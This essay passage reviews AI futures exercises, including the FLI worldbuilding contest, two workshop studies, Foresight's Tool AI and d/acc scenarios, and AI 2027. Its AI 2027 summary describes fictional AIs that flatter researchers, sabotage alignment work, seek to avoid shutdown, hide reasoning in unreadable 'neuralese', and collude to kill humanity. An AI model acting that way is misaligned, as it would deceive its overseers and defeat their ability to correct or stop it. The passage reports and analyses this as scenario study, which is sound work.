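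One of the organisers answered that they had wanted to vary one thing at a time. He pointed out that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about a 20% chance that the gap would be longer than five years. The scenario was unlikely by that estimate, but the contest had only asked for plausible worlds.

Another criticism, harder to answer, came from a user called kokotajlod, almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*. He was happy for the worlds to be good, but he expected entrants to make them good by assuming favourable conditions that nobody can control, such as slow progress in AI or an easy alignment problem. He compared this to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. Writers would have made the virus less infectious and masks more effective. A government that relied on those stories to plan might have imposed lockdowns strict enough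 to damage the economy but too weak to stop the virus.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that the world does well 80% of the time if it is easy and 20% of the time if it is hard. The share of good endings in which alignment was easy is then:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, or 80%.

So even if entrants matched the real odds, the problem would be easy in four out of five hopeful worlds. Someone who studied those worlds for advice would mostly learn what to do when things would probably have gone well anyway.

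Kokotajlo suggested telling entrants to start from realistic conditions and describe actions, however difficult, that lead to a good result. An organiser agreed that success through effort is more interesting than success through luck, and said the institute would think about adjusting the rules.

Jackson Wagner, a finalist in the contest, later admitted to some of this. In his world, governments use prediction markets, where people bet on future events, to make wiser decisions, and they then cooperate to develop AI safely. He wrote that he had made the spread of these markets look effortless, when it was actually unlikely. He was surprised by how gloomy many of the other finalists were about giant corporations and the climate. Many of them didn't seem to realise that alignment was difficult.

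Ending the story in 2045 creates another loophole. One commenter pointed out that a world heading for catastrophe in 2050 could still be getting richer and healthier in 2045, and so satisfy the rules. The institute partly acknowledges this in its first question by asking how AGI has stayed safe "at least so far".

Entrants also tended to attribute the world's success to ideas they already favoured. In *Timeline to 2045*, the blogger dw2 (2022) credits a set of "Singularity Principles" that first appeared in his 2021 book *Vital Foresight*. Wagner was already enthusiastic about prediction markets. The Cambridge researchers, some of whom study AI safety, imagined a vast increase in funding for it. These may all be good ideas, but a contest that requires entrants to imagine success gives them no reason to describe how their favourite ideas might fail.

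### Ten storytellers and a missing watch

In *Hopeful Failure*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) also worry about compulsory optimism, because they argue that people who have to be positive can't criticise. They wanted participants to be hopeful instead, by which they mean imagining something better without pretending that present injustices have gone away.

The researchers recruited ten Black Americans aged 18 to 34 who already used AI writing tools, from autocorrect to ChatGPT. Eight had a bachelor's degree. A screening survey drew 172 responses, and 71 respondents qualified. Each of the ten participants joined one of two 90-minute online workshops and received a $50 voucher.

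The method comes from a Surrealist drawing game in which one player draws a head, another the body and a third the legs, without seeing the whole figure. The lead researcher began with a tale about glowing crystals that open the way to a future where people and AI live side by side. One participant then had eight minutes to write the opening of a story, another wrote the climax, and a third wrote the ending without being able to see the opening. The two workshops produced ten stories.

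In one of them, Sandy, a 16-year-old in 2100, has a watch that plans her day. When it goes missing one morning, she doesn't know what to wear, and she can't leave her bedroom because the watch sets the code for the lock. She shouts until maintenance workers let her out, orders a replacement that will take weeks to arrive, and gets used to managing without it. In another story, a student's AI assistant cooks the wrong meals and sends gibberish to friends, so the student buys a paper calendar and asks people in the neighbourhood for help. In a third, Jane buys a computer chip at Best Buy and implants it so that she can summarise speeches instantly, but she takes it out because she prefers to live at a normal speed.

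Basoah and colleagues call this pattern "hopeful failure". The technology breaks down, and the characters rediscover abilities they had stopped using. In four of the five stories from the first workshop, people end up coping without the AI. In the fifth, which is much darker, people protest against a government that puts AI into their brains, and the government crushes them.

The researchers present the breakdowns as a theme that emerged from the participants, but they had asked for something similar in their instructions. Whoever wrote the middle of a story had to reveal a problem beneath the harmonious surface, and the instructions suggested that AI had played a significant part in it. So the number of failures is weak evidence of what the participants expected. The endings are better evidence, because the researchers only asked how the main character solved the problem. This left room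 for a technical fix, which one story from the second workshop uses. A woman's translation glasses can't understand a stranger in a park, so she visits a "great Eye" that knows every language, and it updates the glasses.

That story led to the most useful discussion. One participant said that people don't always understand her dialect, and that a translation tool should cover dialects as well as languages. Another feared that speakers of small languages would switch to English if AI systems left their languages out. These are specific requirements that a developer could test. However, the group had talked about AI and Black English in an earlier session, so the subject was already on their minds.

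The ten stories also give less information than their number suggests, because each participant contributed to three of them and ideas spread within each workshop. The first group wrote about watches, assistants and other everyday devices, while the second wrote about a centaur, a vampire and a robot cat. For some purposes, the stories are closer to two observations than ten. The researchers acknowledge that their participants were young, lived in one country and didn't include technology enthusiasts, and that older people might have been more sceptical. They don't claim that the group represents Black Americans in general.

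### Six readers of *The Circle*

Participants can also start from an existing novel. *Beyond 'The Circle'* (2026), by Krishna and Alessandro Ianniello, tests this as a method for technology assessment, which means studying a technology's likely effects so that society can respond in time. It uses Dave Eggers's *The Circle* (2013), about a technology company that wants to make everyone's life visible to everyone else.

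Six volunteers took part, four of whom worked in education. They never met, and each spent about two hours on a shared online board that held background material, extracts and instructions. They picked a theme, such as surveillance or burnout, and a school of literary criticism to analyse it with. Then they filled in a "futures triangle" twice, once for the novel and once for the real world. This chart shows how the past holds a society back, what is pushing it now and which imagined futures attract it. Finally, they wrote a very short story, a poem or a provocation that took the future in another direction.

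The volunteers saw the novel as an exaggeration of the present. They thought that laws and criticism still partly restrain surveillance in the real world, while the company in the novel has made it total. In their alternatives, they wanted technology that supports people instead of replacing them, power that comes with responsibility, and institutions that are open about what they do without exposing people's private lives.

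Hardly anyone would oppose these wishes in general terms. They become controversial only when someone applies them, for example by asking whether a school may use AI to read pupils' messages for signs of suicidal thoughts. Neither of the two participants whom Krishna quotes at length describes a future. One says the method would be useful in teaching, and the other says exploring possible futures is valuable.

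Krishna chose a dystopia because she believes hopeful stories about technology encourage readers to accept it uncritically. The volunteers' criticism of surveillance is therefore unsurprising. She acknowledges that people already interested in such questions were more likely to volunteer, that her prompts may have shaped the answers, and that working alone may have made them shallower. She says the method is poorly suited to producing concrete policy recommendations, and recommends it for an earlier stage, when people are still working out what worries them.

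### Who gets to imagine

| | The contest | *Hopeful Failure* | *Beyond 'The Circle'* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 352 people in 144 teams | Ten Black Americans aged 18 to 34 | Six volunteers, four of them in education |
| Time | Three and a half months | 90 minutes | About two hours |
| What they had to assume | AGI by 2040, no catastrophe, a bright future | People and AI live together, but a problem emerges | The world of a dystopian novel |
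| What they produced | Timelines, answers, stories and artworks | Ten stories in three parts | Charts and very short creative pieces |
| What usually puts things right | Institutions, funding and agreements | The characters' own skills and other people's help | Better values |

The different solutions in the last row may reflect what each group was asked to do. The contest asked about governments and arms races, so entrants naturally answered with institutions. The storytellers had eight minutes to write about how one character solved a problem. Nobody gave the Cambridge researchers and the young Black Americans the same task, so the results can't show how far their hopes for AI differ. A researcher could find out fairly cheaply by giving both groups a few of the institute's questions and the first half of Sandy's story.

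Each exercise left some subjects out. None of the institute's 14 questions is about a system that can't understand the person speaking to it, although an entrant could have raised this under human rights. The workshop stories have almost nothing about relations between countries. Sandy's story, for example, tells us that she can't get out of her bedroom, but not whether her society has a treaty on AI.

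Anyone could enter the contest, but it was easier for some people than for others. A strong entry needed people who could understand policy, write fiction, and draw, film or compose. Several readers of the announcement said having to produce artwork would put them off. The extra money for teams helped people who already knew suitable partners, though the institute also offered to help entrants find them. Two of the three winning worlds described here came from people who had worked professionally on the dangers of AI, even though one of the institute's aims was to reach beyond its own network.

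Aguirre explained that the organisers had kept the present centres of power so that entrants could concentrate on AI. Under this rule, Africa could be rising in 2045 but not yet at the centre of world affairs. A finalist team from Kenya had to accept this premise about its own continent. According to Wagner, the team invented "digital nations" that replace today's political divisions, which gets round the rule.

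### Whether anything changed

The institute's best example of a practical result comes from its earlier Augmented Intelligence Summit, held in 2019, where 40 or 50 people invented a future world and acted out roles in it. Aguirre says that this produced the idea of an AI assistant with a legal duty to act in its user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer must, instead of secretly serving the company that made it. He says the idea led to two published papers, and the institute says in its announcement that several of its policy initiatives began at the summit. These are the organisers' own accounts, but they describe a believable route from an imagined world to real work, in which somebody invented an assistant, asked whom it worked for, and found that existing law did not settle the question well.

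There is no comparable account for the 2022 contest. The institute turned the eight top worlds into a podcast series, *Imagine A World*, asking listeners whether they would want to live in each one and endorsing none of them. No public evidence shows that a winning world led to a grant, a research project or a policy. The same is true of the two workshops. Basoah and colleagues hope that developers will learn from the stories, but report no case of a developer changing a product because of them. The contest may still have had unnoticed effects, since ideas can spread without anyone recording where they came from.

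The Future of Life Institute's later contests had different aims from its 2022 contest. *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) offered a grand prize of $20,000 and five prizes of $10,000 for creative work that explained the risks of superintelligence, and it attracted more than 180 submissions. Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest* offered over $100,000 for digital media that would spread the main ideas of one essay by Aguirre. Its entrants publicised Aguirre's answer to how the world might stay safe, whereas the 2022 entrants had to work out their own.

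## Two deliberately different paths: the Foresight Institute's AI Pathways

Aguirre argues that people should build powerful AI tools but not machines that could replace humans. One of the two futures in the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, published in August 2025, takes a similar approach. Foresight, a Californian nonprofit founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology, wanted to describe two ideas that people often mention but seldom work out in detail. "Tool AI" means advanced, controllable systems that speed up progress without replacing human judgement. "d/acc" stands for decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration.

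Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote a report on each, describing a path to 2035. They interviewed experts and revised the drafts after several rounds of comments. Each report had 13 contributors, and nobody contributed to both. Two of the d/acc report's contributors worked at Foresight.

The Government Office for Science's scenarios differ in conditions that officials mostly can't choose, such as how fast AI improves. Petrini and Erkers instead start from a choice about what to build, which makes their project the most direct use of differential technological development among the cases here. The Tool AI path holds back autonomous general systems, while the d/acc path speeds up defences. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out*, the project's announcement on the forum LessWrong, calls the scenarios starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements".

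### Where the two ideas came from

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for Tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. He thought much more capable AI could work the same way, by showing people the best plan it could find and letting them decide whether to follow it.

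Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human* gives a more precise test based on autonomy, generality and capability. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is highly capable. Each has mainly one of these properties, so Aguirre considers them the least worrying kinds of AI. Systems with two are more useful and more dangerous. He wants nobody to build systems that fully combine all three. He compares tools to a chainsaw, as opposed to a pet tiger, and doesn't claim that they are safe.

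The line between a tool and an agent is hard to draw because the same model can be either, depending on how it is used. A chatbot that explains a tax form is a tool. If its user gives it her bank password and tells it to sort out her taxes, it becomes an agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself. Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet*, from the Foresight programme that produced the scenarios, asks students whether the AI in their imagined 2035 is "Tool AI or Replacement AI", which leaves no room for cases like this.

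d/acc is more recent. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, coined the term in his late 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. According to *d/acc*, a chapter of the online work *Technological Metamodernism*, he was responding to the e/acc movement, and the "d" also stands for "differential". Buterin wanted to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software. He argued that such technologies also protect freedom, as Switzerland's mountains once did by making its small self-governing cantons hard to conquer.

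Bostrom mainly cared whether the defence is developed before the weapon. Buterin also cares who controls the defence, because if only a government could protect people from epidemics, it would have great power over them.

Buterin has had to defend this way of thinking. In *On idea-driven ideas* (2025), he says a critic from the AI company Conjecture objected that Buterin starts from an ideology and then tries to make it fit people's other goals. Buterin distinguishes conclusions that people deduce from a broad principle, such as the danger of concentrated power, from conclusions they reach by analysing data without preconceptions. The objection also applies to fiction, because a writer who starts from that principle will be tempted to have village cooperatives succeed and large companies fail, regardless of what would really happen.

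### A world that stops at tools

In the Tool AI scenario, people shift their effort from the race towards AGI to systems that assist them. According to the Foresight Institute, such systems could provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI.

This is most believable in fields where most of the time goes to something other than thinking. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, two to find a promising compound and ten to test it. A tool that cut the search to two months would save 22 months. An autonomous agent that finished the search in two days would save less than two months more, and the testing would still take ten years because patients need time to get better or worse. A software company would lose much more by stopping at tools, since an agent can write a program, test it and correct it without waiting for anybody.

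The scenario includes "capital dividend funds", national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories and pay dividends to citizens. The report calls this universal basic capital. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* uses that term for a government giving people the assets themselves, and distinguishes it from a sovereign wealth fund, whose assets the government owns. The scenario's funds seem closer to a sovereign wealth fund. The difference would matter to people who depended on the dividend, because a future government could cut it more easily than it could confiscate shares they owned themselves.

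Such funds would also have to be very large. To pay each of Britain's roughly 55 million adults £5,000 a year from a 4% return, a fund would need £125,000 per adult, or about £6.9 trillion. That is more than twice what the country produces in a year. Tool AI might eventually create that much wealth, but the government would still have to acquire the shares.

Poverty persists in this future. One reader of the launch post expected less poverty, at least for a while, because automating office work would increase demand for physical work until robots could do most of that too.

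People in the Tool AI world still make the decisions, but the story of the trainee in Leeds shows that this can be a formality. Her firm's AI system might well count as a tool, because it left her to approve the payment she didn't understand. For her to exercise real judgement, the firm would have to give her time to investigate and someone to ask. Both cost money, which a competitor could save by doing without them.

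### What would make companies stop

The Tool AI scenario depends on companies and governments holding back from autonomous general systems even when they could profit from them. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that they wouldn't, because requiring a person to approve each step makes a system slower and more expensive. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own experiments and what to study next will learn more.

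This objection has grown stronger since the scenario was published. Companies were widely deploying agents by 2026, so a government that chose the Tool AI path now would have to take working products away from customers.

Foresight asked Aguirre to test the scenario against such problems in a podcast about its incentives, legal liability and plausibility. His essay proposes making the dangerous combination of autonomy, generality and high capability expensive. Developers and operators of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they had been careful. A victim could recover the full amount from any company involved, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Systems lacking at least one of the properties would be treated more leniently, which gives companies a reason to build tools.

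An invented example shows when this would work. A general-purpose agent handles customers' claims by itself for £0.20 each and makes a serious mistake in one claim in 1,000. An employee using a tool costs £5.20 per claim and makes a serious mistake in one in 4,000. If the company has to pay for the damage, its average cost per claim is:

| Damage from a serious mistake | Agent | Employee with a tool |
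|---|---|---|
| £200 | £0.40 | £5.25 |
| £2,000 | £2.20 | £5.70 |
| £20,000 | £20.20 | £10.20 |

The employee is cheaper only when a mistake costs more than about £6,700. Liability might therefore keep agents out of surgery and power stations but have little effect on their use in handling refunds for late parcels. That may be sensible, but agents would still work almost everywhere except in the most dangerous jobs.

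Liability is weakest against the disasters that worry Aguirre most. If a company worth £10 billion causes £1 trillion of damage, it can pay for only 1% of it, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Compulsory insurance would help cover damage that a company can't pay for, provided insurers could estimate the risk. To prevent extinction, Aguirre relies on direct limits, including a cap on the computing power used to train and run a model. Such caps would have to apply in rival countries too, which is why *AI 2040: Plan A* depends on an agreement between states.

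The Tool AI report says that nearly every expert interviewed preferred this kind of future, at least for the near term. This surprised the same reader, because only one of 39 people in his survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents, though he acknowledged that his question implied a permanent ban. Foresight's side replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that keeps options open, so that society could get used to tools first and develop AGI later, when it was better prepared.

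That is a good reason to wait, but waiting would become harder as the tools improved. A tool that helps programmers write software also helps them write agents. If the cost of building a forbidden system halved each year, a $1 billion project would cost about $1 million after ten years. Governments would then have many more potential violators to detect.

### A world that spreads its defences

In the d/acc scenario, development changes direction because people can make money from resilience. Local energy systems, which had mainly been good for the environment, become profitable thanks to cheaper technology and new sources of income. Small grids with solar panels and batteries buy electricity when it is cheap, sell it when it is expensive and get paid for helping to keep the main grid stable. If the main grid fails, they disconnect at once and keep supplying power. The most successful projects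 stay connected and sell services to the main grid, using the income to grow.

This explains the transition better than the Tool AI scenario can, given its main premise. A town that installs one of these systems gets daily use from it, and protection as a by-product, even if no other town joins in, whereas a company that gives up agents loses money unless its competitors give them up too.

Other changes build on the same idea. AI software moves demand for electricity between the grid, community batteries and parked electric cars. Container farms and seed cooperatives supplement large farms so people have some food if supplies fail. Scientists divide their time between universities, open-source projects and commercial work, and use prediction markets to test their claims. These markets might help, but Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports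 that some researchers doubt they can match the work of expert scientists.

The details were specific enough for the reader of the launch post to check. He wrote that batteries are far too expensive to store several days' electricity, that most scientists would rather specialise, and that container farms with artificial light waste energy. A rough calculation supports his last point. A person needs about 2,000 kilocalories a day, or 2.3 kilowatt-hours. If 3% of the electricity ended up as food energy, which is generous, feeding one person would take about 77 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly ten times what a typical British household uses. The farms could supply salad in an emergency, but hardly any bread. These objections don't refute d/acc, since a community could store grain instead.

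By 2035, people's security depends heavily on where they live. Prosperous communities can afford several days of backup power, while poorer regions remain vulnerable. The report describes this as a division between the "resilient" and the "brittle", and Petrini and Erkers deserve credit for including it. The problem is more serious than unequal access to backup power, because an epidemic that starts in a brittle region can spread to resilient ones.

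### When attackers get the same tools

The d/acc scenario depends on defence staying ahead of attack while powerful technology spreads to many people. An AI system that helps a hospital find weaknesses in its software can also help a criminal find them, and the criminal needs only one that the hospital hasn't repaired.

Other scenario writers disagree about who would benefit more. In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, described scenarios with one branch in which decentralised AI makes society more resilient and another in which open systems fuel cyberattacks. In Open Frontier, one of the Government Office for Science's futures, attackers generally outpace defenders. These futures are also imagined, so they show that informed people take the danger seriously, but not how likely it is.

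Decentralisation can reduce the risk of everything failing at once, even when it leads to more failures on average. If 1,000 hospitals each run their own systems, and each has a 99.9% chance of withstanding a year's attacks, an average of one will fail each year. If a single, better protected supplier served all 1,000 and had a 99.99% chance of holding out, the average would fall to a tenth of a hospital a year. But if that supplier failed, every hospital would fail on the same day. A country might reasonably accept more small failures to avoid this.

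The argument works only if failures stay local and independent. If all 1,000 hospitals download the same free software, one flaw can expose them all. A virus also spreads between communities, so a single attacker with the right biological knowledge could defeat a thousand of them.

Buterin returned to these problems in January 2025 in *d/acc: One Year Later*. He considered making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hijacks it to cause a catastrophe, which would give many people a reason to improve their security. He also accepted that defences might not be ready if superintelligence arrived within a few years. He discussed a "soft pause" as a last resort, which would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. This would require industrial AI chips to have regular authorisation from international bodies, a highly centralised measure despite his aim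 of protecting a decentralised world.

Some people who work on alignment have a deeper objection. They expect that among many AI systems, those that seek power will gradually acquire more of it, or that the most capable will bargain with one another and leave humans out. Supporters of d/acc prefer many specialised systems with limited tasks and budgets, so that no system has an unlimited goal. It is uncertain whether such limits would hold, or how quickly they might fail. Microgrids and seed cooperatives would offer little protection against a superintelligence that had escaped control.

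In the Future of Life Institute's *How we keep humans in control of AI with Beatrice Erkers* (2025), Erkers discusses combining the two paths. They would complement each other in some ways, since limits on the most capable systems would give defenders more time, and wider defences would reduce the damage when somebody broke the limits. The political difficulty is that enforcing the Tool AI path would require governments to track who owns large numbers of AI chips, while many people are attracted to d/acc because they don't want governments to have that kind of power.

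### Putting odds on the milestones

Foresight worked with Metaculus to publish questions about important milestones in both scenarios. People can submit forecasts until 2030, five years before the end of the scenarios. A $5,000 prize for the eight best commenters ended in November 2025. It rewarded the quality of arguments, presumably because nobody could check most forecasts for years.

Foresight's project page doesn't give the forecasters' current probabilities, so readers learn what would have to happen in each scenario but not how likely anyone thinks it is. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute had combined scenarios and forecasts more closely in 2023, in a separate workshop also called AI Pathways. Professional forecasters and subject specialists attached probabilities to scenarios for 2030 to identify the policies that would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI.

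A probability for the right milestone can correct the impression a story leaves. Suppose that forecasters gave a 15% chance to a law that the Tool AI path couldn't do without. The whole path could then be at most 15% likely, however convincing the later chapters were. If they also thought that companies would keep general agents out of hospitals in 60% of the cases where the law passed, the chance of both would be:

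0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, or 9%.

A politician would learn more by comparing the 60% with the chance that, without the law, companies would keep agents out of hospitals anyway. If that chance was 55%, the law would hardly be worth fighting for, and if it was 5%, it might be the most important vote of her career. Even then, countries that pass such a law may already be more cautious about AI than others, which could explain part of the difference between the two percentages.

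People can also score forecasts afterwards. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, commissioned forecasts about AI progress from Metaculus. Prieto (2023) examined them for bias and accuracy in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. A similar review of the Foresight questions could show whether the forecasters had understood the obstacles on each path. It couldn't show that the scenarios were wrong, since Petrini and Erkers never said they were likely. But if no country had passed anything like the liability law by 2030, supporters of Tool AI would know they needed another way to make companies stop.

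## AI 2027: a forecast written as a story

Petrini and Erkers left it to others to estimate how likely their scenarios were. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a story also meant as a prediction. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, as it builds AI systems that gradually take over the work of building better ones. In October 2027, a committee votes on whether to keep using one of these systems. Depending on the vote, the story ends in human extinction or a peaceful world under American control. According to the AI Futures Project, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

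The project is a small nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on governance. He wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialises in AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their text to make it more engaging.

### How they wrote it

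The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it and started again. When they came to the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped to play war games in which people took the roles of governments and companies. They considered using one of these games as the plot, but decided only to borrow ideas from them.

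The scenario's home page mentions about 25 such exercises and comments from over 100 people. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page mentions hundreds of reviewers, and gives the number of exercises as "more than a dozen" in one place and "over 30" in another. The team may have counted at different dates. In the standard version of the game, 8 to 14 people play for four hours. It starts in April 2027, when an American company has just automated programming and China has stolen its model. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in world war.

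In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news, Kokotajlo estimated that AI 2027 took five people more than half a year. They finished a draft in December 2024, collected comments, and spent the next few months revising it and building the website.

Five research supplements support the forecast, covering computing power, when AI will match the best programmers, how fast it will improve after that, what goals it might have, and how well companies can protect it from theft. The forecast mostly extends existing trends up to the end of 2026. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the story. The team thought events from then on could plausibly move up to about five times faster or slower than described.

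None of the supplements is about politics, although the ending depends on a committee vote. When Sun asked how the team had modelled political events, Kokotajlo said they had asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and used their best guess. An earlier draft wrongly predicted that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would become law.

### From a clumsy assistant to a hidden opponent

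In mid-2025 the AI agents on sale can order a burrito, but they bungle many other tasks. OpenBrain concentrates on systems that speed up AI research, because it wants to beat its American rivals and DeepCent, an invented Chinese company. Each system helps to build the next one:

| System | Date in the story | Speed of OpenBrain's research into better algorithms | How well its goals match the company's |
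|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 times normal | Often tells researchers what they want to hear |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | Mostly aligned |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, rising to 10 by June | Honest only about things its trainers can check |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 times | Works against the company |

In February 2027, Chinese agents steal Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. OpenBrain's next system, Agent-3, reasons in "neuralese" instead of English. Neuralese consists of long lists of numbers that carry far more information than words but that people can't read. As far as the writers knew at the time, no leading company in the real world had done this with its best models.

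OpenBrain mainly trains Agent-4 to succeed at difficult tasks. Its trainers reward honesty too, but outside a few fields they can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. Agent-3 then finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment work, as if the copies without the noise had been sabotaging it. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and takeover.

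The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more, but the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee with the company's managers. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

### Six votes to four

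In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 carries on more cautiously. It designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, but the President refuses because America is winning. Both countries build robot armies. In 2029 their AIs arrange a peace in which both sides switch to Consensus-1, a system that the AIs designed together and that secretly serves them. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

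In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Engineers lock the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate. Researchers ask isolated copies the same questions, catch them contradicting one another, and get Agent-4 shut down. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English, so people can read what it is planning. Safer-1 makes research only 20 times faster, whereas Agent-4 had reached 70 times. To protect America's lead, the President shuts down the most advanced projects of five rival companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain.

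By January 2028 researchers have a system that is readable and aligned, and by April they have a superintelligence. China's misaligned AI secretly betrays its own government in a deal with the American one. Poverty disappears, and the United States dominates a new world government. Ten to twenty executives and officials control the AI, and the AI Futures Project leaves open whether they ever give up that power.

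The two endings differ by the votes of two committee members, but in the slowdown ending researchers also solve the alignment problem in about three months. The writers concede that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, and they don't recommend it as a plan. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in *Footnotes* that it was harder to write than the race ending because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

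Kokotajlo had criticised the Future of Life Institute's contest for encouraging entrants to assume that alignment would be easy, but his own team made a similar assumption in the slowdown ending. They did at least start from bad conditions and say where they had been generous. In that ending, humanity's survival depends on many things going right besides one brave vote.

### Why they didn't write a report

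Kokotajlo writes scenarios mainly because he learns from them. Going year by year forces him to ask what each event would lead to. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he realised that companies that had fallen behind in the race would suddenly want more regulation. In one of the war games, somebody proposed using superhuman AI to build a reliable lie detector. Kokotajlo said his team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until then. The players saw that two rival governments could test each other's leaders every day, which would make a treaty much easier to enforce. The president in the game also tested his own staff, found that many of them were disloyal, and set off a coup and a countercoup.

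He also wants people to be able to disagree precisely. Two people who have each written a dated scenario can look for the first point where their stories differ, and they know when events will show who was right. An expert who never writes anything down can't be shown to be wrong in this way. The AI Futures Project's *Our first project* similarly says the aim was to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions such as "doom" and "utopia".

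Kokotajlo said most fiction is dangerous to learn from because it aims to entertain or prove a point. His team instead chose the scenario's events because they seemed likely, and Alexander made them entertaining afterwards. This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection to treating stories as evidence, since nobody chose the events to make a good film. But readers still see the entertaining version, and absorbed readers notice fewer implausible details, whatever the writer's motive.

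Alexander is more open about wanting to influence people. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, he hoped the scenario would make superintelligence within three to five years feel plausible, or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the same blog, he wrote that the supplements turn a "cool story" into a contribution to debate, and complained that many readers hadn't noticed them. He also hoped that when researchers consider letting AI think in neuralese, they will remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in the story. A report could give the same warning, but it would probably be harder to remember.

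### The earlier forecast and the new one

Many readers took the scenario seriously because of Kokotajlo's blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It grew out of a workshop in which people wrote stories about the future under a time limit, and took him about two months of half-time work. He predicted that AI models would reason in written steps, that companies would improve answers by using more computing power for each one, that training a model would cost $100 million, and that America would restrict exports of AI chips.

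Alexander called the post almost entirely right and listed three errors. Kokotajlo had expected America to restrict chip exports in mid-2024 and AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. This is an impressive record for a forecast written in 2021, but it is a single forecast, and people remember it because it did well. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of people could have written something as accurate but were too busy building AI or trying to make it safe.

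When the AI Futures Project graded the new scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 it revised this to "more like 75%". A simple calculation shows what these figures would mean if the same ratio held for the whole story, counting from April 2025:

| Event | Date in the story | At 75% of the pace | At 65% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
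| AI matches the best programmers, but faster and cheaper | March 2027 | November 2027 | March 2028 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | November 2028 | May 2029 |

This isn't a forecast, because the story's later dates depend on AI speeding up research. If that doesn't happen, the delay could be decades, and if it does, a slow start would matter much less. The grades therefore support the scenario's picture of 2025 but are still weak evidence about its picture of late 2027.

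Even the exact predictions can be hard to check. AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of how well AI fixes real software. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 benchmark problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct answers.

The forecast of automated programming relies partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete half the time. When the scenario came out, this length had been doubling about every four months since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time at 89 days. The trend has held up so far, but METR may not be able to tell whether it continues. In May it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with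 its current tasks, and by March 2027 the AI in the story handles tasks that take people years.

The project also invited critics to bet. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI wouldn't reach the programming milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that the new scenario would prove less accurate than the 2021 post. He will receive $100 if he is right and pay $800 if he is wrong, so the bet makes sense for him only if he thinks the new scenario has less than about an 11% chance of being at least as accurate.

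### The most likely year and the middle year

The title refers to the year in which the team thought superhuman AI was most likely to arrive (the mode of their forecast). Their medians, the dates by which they thought it equally likely to have arrived or not, were later.

A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can be earlier than their median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 47% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2029. This forecaster would set a story in 2027 and still think there was a 75% chance that AGI would arrive after that year.

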